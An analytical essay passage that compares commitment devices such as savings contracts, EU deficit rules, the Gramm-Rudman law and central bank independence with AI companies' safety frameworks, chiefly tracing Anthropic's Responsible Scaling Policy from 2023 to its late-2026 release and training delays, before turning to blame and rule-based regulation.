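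Suppose a saver signs a contract that penalizes her for missing a deposit. She expects that keeping the cash on the due date will be worth 140 pesos to her, so she picks a penalty of 150. When the day comes, keeping the cash is worth 250 pesos to her, so she keeps it and pays the penalty. She has lost 150 pesos and still has no savings. With a penalty of 300, she would have made the deposit and paid no penalty. A weak commitment can therefore be worse than either a strong one or none, and people who underestimate the temptation will tend to choose a weak one.

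John's review of similar studies finds that often fewer than half of the people who adopt such contracts follow through. In one exception, the experimenters set large stakes and participants chose modest targets. Signing a contract is also not good evidence that people know what they need. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 gym members and found that many who accepted a contract to exercise more would also accept one to exercise less.

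A promise can do some good even if there is no penalty for breaking it. *Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance* reports a field experiment in which university students could sign a nonbinding agreement to stay on track for graduation. Those offered it took and passed more exams, while a reminder alone made no difference. This is encouraging for voluntary safety policies, at least for work that staff want to do but tend to put off. But a company that keeps its safety promises can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, a risk the students did not face.

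### Budget rules

Governments are tempted to spend borrowed money and leave the debt to their successors. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact is meant to prevent this by limiting each member's annual deficit to 3 percent of national income and its debt to 60 percent, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour.

Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, compared members' budgets from 1998 to 2019 with the four main rules of the Stability and Growth Pact. They called the record mixed, with governments meeting the limits only about half the time. They deliberately ignored the many exceptions the law allows, so a country could miss a limit without breaking the law. FEPS's *EU Fiscal Rules* (2023) is more critical, saying that members often breached the rules and that the rules failed to prevent debt crises.

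The weakest part of the pact was its enforcement. Germany had pushed for the pact in the 1990s, largely to restrain countries it thought less disciplined. By 2003 Germany was itself over the limit, along with France. The member governments' finance ministers, who had to decide whether to move toward sanctions, suspended the procedure against both. The case closely fits Seip's claim. Each minister also had a reason to be lenient, since his own country might be next. When the pandemic began, the EU had never fined a government for running too large a deficit.

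Verification was poor too. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be more than 12 percent of national income, about three times the figure its predecessor had reported. The deficit eventually came to over 15 percent.

A rule that people often break can still change what they do. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, estimated what deficits would have looked like without the limit. They found that the limit had drawn deficits toward it, so there were fewer very large deficits but also fewer surpluses. Governments treated the limit partly as a target, as Korobkin's reveler did when he played his stereo at 99 decibels.

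The pact also had an escape clause, for "a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the Union as a whole". Agence Europe's *Conditions for activating general escape clause of Stability Pact are fulfilled* reports that finance ministers agreed on March 23, 2020 that the pandemic met this condition. Few economists would have wanted them to refuse, but the suspension lasted until the end of 2023, long after the worst of the downturn. Suspending a rule gives its opponents time to replace it, and governments replaced the old rules in 2024 without ever fully returning to them.

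The argument has continued under the new rules. In October 2025 the European Fiscal Board, the EU's independent budget watchdog, complained that the European Commission had relaxed its scrutiny during the changeover (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*). Five months later the board found the Commission's review of the 2026 budgets too rigid (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*).

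The United States tried a more automatic device in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which set falling deficit targets that would reach zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the target by more than a small margin, the law would trigger across-the-board cuts to most defense spending and many domestic programs without another vote.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
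|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The law depended on a deficit forecast made around the start of each fiscal year, which made it easy to get around. Optimistic assumptions about growth could lower the forecast, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out larger. Congress also moved a military payday from one fiscal year into another. When the targets became too hard to meet, Congress wrote easier ones. By 1990 a weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks had pushed the deficit so high that the automatic cuts would have cut the programs they covered by about a third. Nobody had expected to carry out cuts on that scale, and Congress abolished the targets instead.

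The threat did help force the president and Congress into a large agreement on taxes and spending that autumn. The law that replaced the targets worked better for most of the 1990s. It capped the spending that Congress votes on each year and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. Congress controls those things, whereas a recession can raise the deficit even when Congress keeps its promises. But once the budget moved into surplus in 1998, Congress got around the caps by labeling ordinary spending an emergency.

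### Handing the choice to a central banker

Governments have had more success with monetary policy, which many of them no longer set themselves. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed why this might help. A government that controls the money supply is tempted to create surprise inflation to raise output. People come to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output, which is another case of time inconsistency. Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and letting that person decide.

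In a simple version, the government wants output 2 percent above what the economy can sustain, each point of surprise inflation raises output by 1 percent, and random shocks push output up or down by a typical 4 percent. The public dislikes swings in output and inflation equally. A banker who gives inflation χ times as much weight as the public does will produce average inflation of 2/χ percent, but will let a share χ/(1 + χ) of each shock through to output. Adding the average squares of inflation and of the swings in output gives the public's loss:

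4/χ² + 16(1 + χ²)/(1 + χ)²

| Banker's weight on inflation (χ) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 2% | 1/2 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 2/3 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 6/7 | 12.2 |
| No concern for anything else | 0% | All of it | 16.0 |

The best central banker is about twice as averse to inflation as the public. One who is six times as averse does slightly more harm than the temptation to inflate that she was appointed to resist, because she does too little in a recession. Lohmann's escape clause was meant to handle the worst of those recessions. By the same reasoning, a government should probably choose someone somewhat more cautious than the public to approve AI models, but not someone who would refuse everything.

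The evidence that delegation works is fairly good. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. It found no sign of slower growth or of the larger swings in output that Rogoff's model predicts. The economist Adam Posen objected that low inflation and independent central banks might both result from something else, such as a financial industry that opposes inflation and has the political power to resist it. The comparison can't rule this out. But when Britain unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the inflation rate implied by long-term government bonds fell within days, too quickly for a change in national attitudes to explain it.

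Making a central bank legally independent does not guarantee that politicians will respect its independence either. Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, but between 2019 and 2021 its president dismissed three governors and pressed for lower interest rates while prices were rising. Inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. Independent banks can also misjudge. The Federal Reserve decided that a rise in US inflation would be temporary, but inflation passed 9 percent in 2022. The Fed then raised interest rates sharply and reversed most of the rise in inflation, without politicians having to vote for the painful measures.

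### Where this leaves a company's own safety policy

The bank in Mindanao kept the savers' accounts locked because it had no stake in their spending. European ministers judged colleagues who would later judge them, and Congress could repeal its own targets with another law. On its own, a company's published safety framework resembles the deficit targets, because the company decides whether it has complied and can rewrite the framework. Laws now add some outside enforcement, but California's still lets a developer change its thresholds if it gives reasons, and the maximum fine of $1 million looks too small to deter, like the penalties that John's savers chose.

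It also helped when compliance was easy to check. Anyone can see a bank balance, and governments publish inflation figures every month, but budget forecasts can be too optimistic. Promises in AI safety frameworks vary in how easily outsiders can check them. An outsider can easily see whether a company has published a promised report, and can count the exploits a model produces if the company provides access, but a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to check.

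A rule may still fail despite verification and enforcement if it becomes too hard to keep. Quitting smoking is harder than leaving money in an account, which is probably one reason most of the smokers failed even though a bank held their deposits. The American deficit law collapsed when keeping it would have meant cutting programs by a third. Filters, tests and reports cost a large AI company little compared with its revenue, so it is reasonable to expect the company to keep promises about them. A promise to stop training or selling its best model is harder to keep, because the sacrifice grows with the company's success and the strength of its rivals. Unless someone outside can enforce it, such a promise is likely to fail just when it matters. These cases are few and differ in many other ways, but none of them gives much reason to expect a company to do better without outside enforcement.

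Schelling's smoker owes the $100 for any cigarette he smokes without giving 24 hours' notice, so he can still change his mind, but not in the moment of craving. A company could make a similarly simple improvement to its safety policy by promising that any weakening will take effect only six months after it is announced. It could still correct a bad threshold, but not in the week it wanted to release a model that crossed it. The delay would have to be written into a contract or a law, since otherwise the company could drop it along with the threshold.

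## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Without outside enforcement, a company is least likely to keep a promise to stop training or selling its best model. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, before it ever had to pause. In November 2026 it held back new models, although no rule required it to. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, so its record is the longest.

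### The promise and its footnote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, when language models were little more than chatbots. It introduced AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards a model would need once its abilities passed a certain point. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

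Anthropic publicly promised that it would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were late. Karnofsky says that a long voluntary pause was never one of his main hopes. He expected that a company that had publicly named a safeguard would work hard on it to avoid embarrassment. The threat of a pause can motivate people even if its author doubts that anyone will carry it out, but only as long as those people believe the threat.

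The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund report that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2, in October 2024, had a much broader clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

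The broader clause made the promise depend on the least careful rival. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has a 30 percent chance of passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Anthropic would then probably be free to proceed when its own rule would otherwise have required it to stop. METR's original proposal had included a similar exception, but a developer using it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

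Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy. According to its public version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2 extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed tests, which are a reasonable concern given what review deadlines may have done at the FDA.

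By December 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions, the latest of which Anthropic (2026) dates to July 8.

| Version | In force from | Notable content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels, the promise to pause and a narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | A broader escape clause; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs; two separate thresholds for automated AI research |
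| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Level-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause; Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; a clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
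| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | The text in force during the November 2026 pause |

### What the rule achieved

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level-3 safeguards because of uncertainty about biological risk. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this work largely because the policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks.

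Once the filters existed, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Someone also had to decide which customers deserved an exemption and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Without a published goal, each department could have left these tasks to another. The policy also made one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring they got done.

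Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it thought the safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky noticed that when staff later considered loosening a filter, someone would often point out that they would have to justify it in the next update. Staff could still loosen the filter, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish. This pressure came from having to explain the change, and a policy can require that without threatening a pause.

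The policy influenced other companies too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. However, Anthropic says it put the level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Its success therefore shows that the rule could get the company to add safeguards, but not that the company would have accepted a long pause.

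The results in security were more mixed, partly because staff disagreed about whether level 3 covered theft by skilled employees. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the requirement the same month Anthropic switched on the safeguards. If Karnofsky was right that the company couldn't have stopped such insiders in time, the amendment may have corrected a bad requirement. But a company that expected to fail a sound requirement might have made the same change. Anthropic published the amendment, so outsiders could see the timing.

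### Pressure on risk assessments

The next thresholds would have been much more expensive to meet, because they were expected to require protection against state-backed thieves. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. The research organization RAND called the highest grade of such security "currently not possible" in a report that Anthropic cites. An evaluator who found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would in effect have been telling the company to stop, perhaps for years.

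Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and also pressure to say that safeguards were on track. Even if he is right that the company made no unreasonable calls, pressure can influence which answer people choose when unclear evidence supports several reasonable ones.

The evidence on automated research was unclear. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds for automated research. It added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

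Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it was managing the risk that a model might pursue aims of its own. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying on a finding that the threshold had not been crossed. It published the Opus 4.6 report the same day. This is a good way to reduce the pressure to reach a convenient finding, because that finding no longer saves anyone the work. But it only works for responses that are practical to repeat for every model, such as writing a report, and not for a precautionary pause of a year.

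Milder consequences for a finding would also reduce the pressure, but the rule would then prevent less harm each time someone applied it. Suppose a model is dangerous. Under a harsh rule, evaluators admit this one time in five, and the resulting pause prevents 100 units of harm. Under a mild rule, they admit it nine times in ten, and the extra safeguards prevent 15 units. On average, the harsh rule prevents 20 units and the mild rule 13.5.

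The mild rule is better than the harsh one once we count the harm from false reassurance. If governments and customers believe a wrong finding that the model is safe, they may take fewer precautions of their own. If each such finding does 10 units of harm, the harsh rule's benefit falls from 20 to 12, while the mild rule's falls from 13.5 to 12.5. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that pressure on evaluators matters most when many people rely on their findings.

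### Version 3

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, a year after Karnofsky had begun pushing for it. It removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons: it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping it in name only, because critics can at least see what has changed.

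The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments, which hold regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company commits to keeping its level-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, became recommendations.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the old policy and waited for another to move first, all of them would keep strong safeguards, whereas under the new policy all of them would keep weak ones. In practice, a single careless rival could have led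 the others to weaken their safeguards under the old policy, while the new one requires some company to strengthen its safeguards first.

One promise in the policy could help with this. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at similar cost.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with more openness. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on its released models and some it uses only internally. If the company decides to proceed partly because a model adds little to the danger from other models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

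Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that are "ambitious but achievable". One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. The company aimed to finish by January 1, 2027, but was only moderately confident that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on October 6, 2026. This supports Karnofsky's view that a goal can get work done without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged that it had been met.

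The thresholds kept changing. By August 2026, Anthropic had updated those for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

### The argument about rivals

Anthropic defended version 3 mainly by arguing that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused while others continued, Anthropic argued, less careful companies might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

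A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, put rough numbers on this argument. If advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it first and 60 percent when a rival does, dropping out looks like a bad bet.

But Anthropic might stay in the race and lose, and its presence might make everyone hurry. Let *w* be the probability that Anthropic wins if it stays in, and *h* the amount by which its racing lowers the chance of a good outcome, whoever wins. Staying in gives a chance of

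0.6 + 0.2*w* − *h*

while dropping out gives 0.6. If *w* is one in three, staying in is better only when *h* is below about 7 percentage points. The argument about rivals therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the others as well as on how much safer it is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks the company makes up for this by setting an example that others feel pressure to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts this because he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so having others copy them does little to make up for having others race.

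A pause might also help by alarming governments, in which case dropping out would give more than 0.6. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also rejects the idea that the companies all want to leave the race but can't, because some that are not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone could specify them in advance.

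Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise on paper but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option, although their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

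Their objection to the escape clause also applies, with less force, to the policy that replaced it. Anthropic can still justify a risky model by pointing to its rivals, so it still gains by finding that the added risk is small. Karnofsky also objected to using the clause because he expected that it would alarm nobody and that other companies would learn to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. But they may learn the same thing from Anthropic dropping the promise, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

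Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise, such as to pause for up to eight weeks when safeguards were late and then publish its reasons for continuing or stopping. A company would not usually lose its place at the frontier in eight weeks, so the argument about rivals is much weaker against a pause of that length than against one of several years. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

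### A promise people relied on

Even if pausing had become a bad idea, Anthropic might have owed something to people who had counted on its promise. Schelling's smoker mostly harms himself if he tears up the contract he made with himself, but someone who makes a promise to other people can't normally release himself from it just because he has changed his mind.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the text always allowed revisions and contained the escape clause. Williams and Freund reply that the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

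The company also benefited from its reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He doesn't say whether the promise to pause was one of those practices. But because Anthropic recruits people partly on its safety record, it should expect that some of them relied on its best-known safety policy.

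Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that it is wrong to loosen a commitment. He fears that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. This is a good reason to allow revision, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who took a job because of the old policy. Anthropic could have given them notice, but version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it.

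The loss of trust could also make later commitments less useful. Rivals are less likely to match a safeguard they expect Anthropic to drop, and employees are less likely to work toward a deadline that Anthropic may abandon.

### A threshold reached by forecast

Version 3 kept a threshold for automated research. Under the text in force from July, one way AI can meet it is by contributing enough to research to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August Anthropic reported that the speedup was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by July 15.

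*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speedup of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that researchers at both were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to the threshold, people can honestly disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

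On November 10, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold.

This is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that people can assess risk more honestly when the answer doesn't force a pause. Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for proof, even though declaring it early could have embarrassed a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress. But the declaration also required little of Anthropic. Under version 3, the company had to pursue goals on its Roadmap, such as keeping complete records of critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats. It had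 said that it could not commit on its own to the stricter measures it recommended for the industry. Anthropic also had another reason to be candid, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

### The November pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower development. Two months later, ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

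On November 18, as Anthropic was about to list its shares, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, so they probably didn't all want a stricter pause rule.

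On November 30 Amodei announced several measures that press reports sometimes confused with one another. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as adding that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

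Separately, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

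*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though one morning's price doesn't show that caution is profitable.

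Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This is probably because other research would continue, so Anthropic should be able to train a better model in January than it could have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

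The estimate is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic has greatly slowed AI, but it is less useful for judging whether the delay will achieve its stated purpose. Security engineers still get six more weeks to protect the weights before there are any to steal. Whether that is enough depends on how much they can fix by January, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied.

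The 14-day wait could matter more if it lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

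Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Neither had evidence, and outsiders can't easily assess a promise defined only by when a training run starts.

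### What the old promise would have required

Defenders of case-by-case judgment can fairly say that Anthropic held back without a rule, as it had with Mythos Preview in April. It also chose measures aimed at particular weaknesses in its filters, monitoring and security. A policy written in 2023 might have missed some of these weaknesses. The company also accepted some delay despite the argument about rivals.

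Defenders of rules can fairly say that nobody could have relied on this decision beforehand. Anthropic set the requirements for its classifiers and security, and it will decide when they are met. The company also had to delay because its safeguards weren't ready when it wanted to start training, a problem that an early, credible rule is meant to prevent. But the old policy had not solved this problem either, because staff saw little hope of meeting its security requirements beyond level 3.

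The old policy's higher threshold for automated research was close to the one Anthropic now says it has met, though the wording had changed. If the old policy had still been in force in November 2026 and Anthropic had made the same finding, the company would have needed security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky had thought that was out of reach without something close to a pause. Anthropic would then have had to stop for much longer than six weeks, use the escape clause, or rewrite the policy. The escape clause would probably have been available, because several rivals were close behind.

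So the old promise might have produced a public admission rather than a long pause. That admission could still have been valuable, and defenders of the promise can reasonably regret losing it. But the same pressure Karnofsky described might have kept Anthropic from declaring the threshold met.

Amodei now wants the US government to have the power to block a model's training or release if it poses an unacceptable risk. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather stop models whose safeguards have not kept up than limit the computing power used in AI research, because stopping models gives companies a reason to build the safeguards. The reasoning is much the same as in Anthropic's original policy, but a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Amodei also wants a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while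 the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have a government make them than the companies.

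## Which decisions outsiders can check and trust

Moving contested judgments from companies to a government, as Lifland would prefer, does not make them easier for outsiders to assess. Most people will never see the test results or discussions behind a deployment decision. Rules seem to help, because a published limit is easier to check than a claim that a risk was "acceptable". But expecting blame also changes how people decide, and not always for the better.

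### Who gets the blame

People usually blame someone who releases a harmful product more than someone who withholds a useful one. Similarly, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) that many people said they would refuse a vaccine that could kill a child, even if it would kill far fewer children than the disease. Parents can identify a vaccine that harmed their child, but they can rarely trace harm to an official who delayed one.

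Suppose a new AI model has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 80 units of harm, and withholding a safe one forfeits 20 units of benefit. Releasing the model is right when 80*p* is less than 20(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below 20 percent. Now suppose an official expects full blame for any harm but only a quarter of the blame for a forfeited benefit. She compares 80*p* with 5(1 − *p*) and refuses any model with more than about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous.

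A company is often in the opposite position. It notices every sale it loses by withholding a model, while the victims of an attack may never learn which model the attackers used. If it bears the whole loss of 20 but only a quarter of the harm, it compares an expected harm of 20*p* with an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*) and releases any model with less than a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. More blame for harmful releases would therefore improve the company's decisions but worsen the official's.

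People also judge decisions by how they turn out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and told all participants the same odds of success. Participants thought worse of the decision if they read that the patient had died. This is one reason decision-makers like rules. Someone who released a model under a published limit can say that she followed it, whatever happened next. That protects careful people from unfair blame, but it would also protect someone who followed the fifty-exploit rule and released a model whose ten exploits could each shut down a hospital.

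### Putting a price on lives

Blame is especially severe when someone has openly weighed lives against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either to save a five-year-old boy or to meet the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two boys to save, people thought better of him for deliberating at length.

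Tetlock calls a choice between a boy's life and money a taboo tradeoff, and a choice between two boys' lives a tragic one. Deciding whether to release a model that finds software flaws can be either. Hospitals could use the model to protect their patients and criminals could use it to attack hospitals, so lives are at stake either way, but the developer also stands to make money. If a company spends three months on the decision, people may credit its care or be disgusted, depending on whether they notice the lives on both sides or the money.

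Courts can punish this kind of weighing too. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer estimated that deaths in such fires cost the company $2.40 per car. (The judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.)

The economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish a company more harshly for having analyzed a risk. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case in which a carmaker had not fixed a dangerous design. Companies that had compared the cost of the repair with the lives it would save tended to be punished more severely than those that had not. Using a higher value for each life tended to increase the awards, even though a company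 that values lives more highly will spend more on safety. Viscusi thought jurors were taking the company's value for a life as a starting point and then going above it to send a message.

His participants answered a questionnaire, without lawyers to explain the analysis or other jurors to argue with, so real juries may be less severe. But a company's lawyers could advise against writing such analyses down without being sure of the effect.

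Public anger at a safety tradeoff may depend less on whether it was stated in advance than on how it was worded and who stated it. British nuclear regulators publish the risk of death they will tolerate, and American aviation guidance has its one-in-a-billion limit, without causing much public anger. But these are limits on risk that don't mention a price, and a public body applies them to everyone. GM's memo put a dollar value on deaths, and the company had kept it private. Tetlock reported in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003) that people who are outraged by a taboo tradeoff will often accept it once someone describes it as routine or tragic.

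Publishing a limit early lets people object before anyone has been hurt, when the limit is still easy to change. But their anger can return after a serious attack. Lawyers would quote the limit, and American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as a minimum, not a complete defense. So publishing the limit early probably makes some of the outrage come sooner but doesn't prevent the rest. It should work best when a public body has approved the limit, because the company then won't seem to have decided alone how many deaths to accept.

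Anthropic's Risk Reports may run into this problem. Williams and Freund point out that the company can use them to say that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high while it goes ahead with its own models. The public would benefit from that admission, but after a disaster it could hurt Anthropic as the 1973 memo hurt GM. If the companies that write candidly suffer most for it, others will write less.

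Companies are already disclosing less. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), average scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and the most capable models were the least transparent. Fear of blame is only one possible reason; companies also want to keep secrets from competitors.

### Five hundred requirements or thirty-one

Outsiders might also trust rules more because they expect different officials to apply them the same way. *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by the Australian sociologist John Braithwaite and psychologist Valerie Braithwaite, examined this belief by comparing nursing home regulation in the United States and Australia. American inspectors had more than 500 specific requirements to check, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, such as whether a home gave its residents privacy and a homelike environment.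 Most lawyers would expect the Americans to be more consistent.

The Braithwaites concluded that the Australian ratings of nursing homes were considerably more reliable than the American ones. When independent raters assessed the same Australian homes, the correlation between their overall scores was above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

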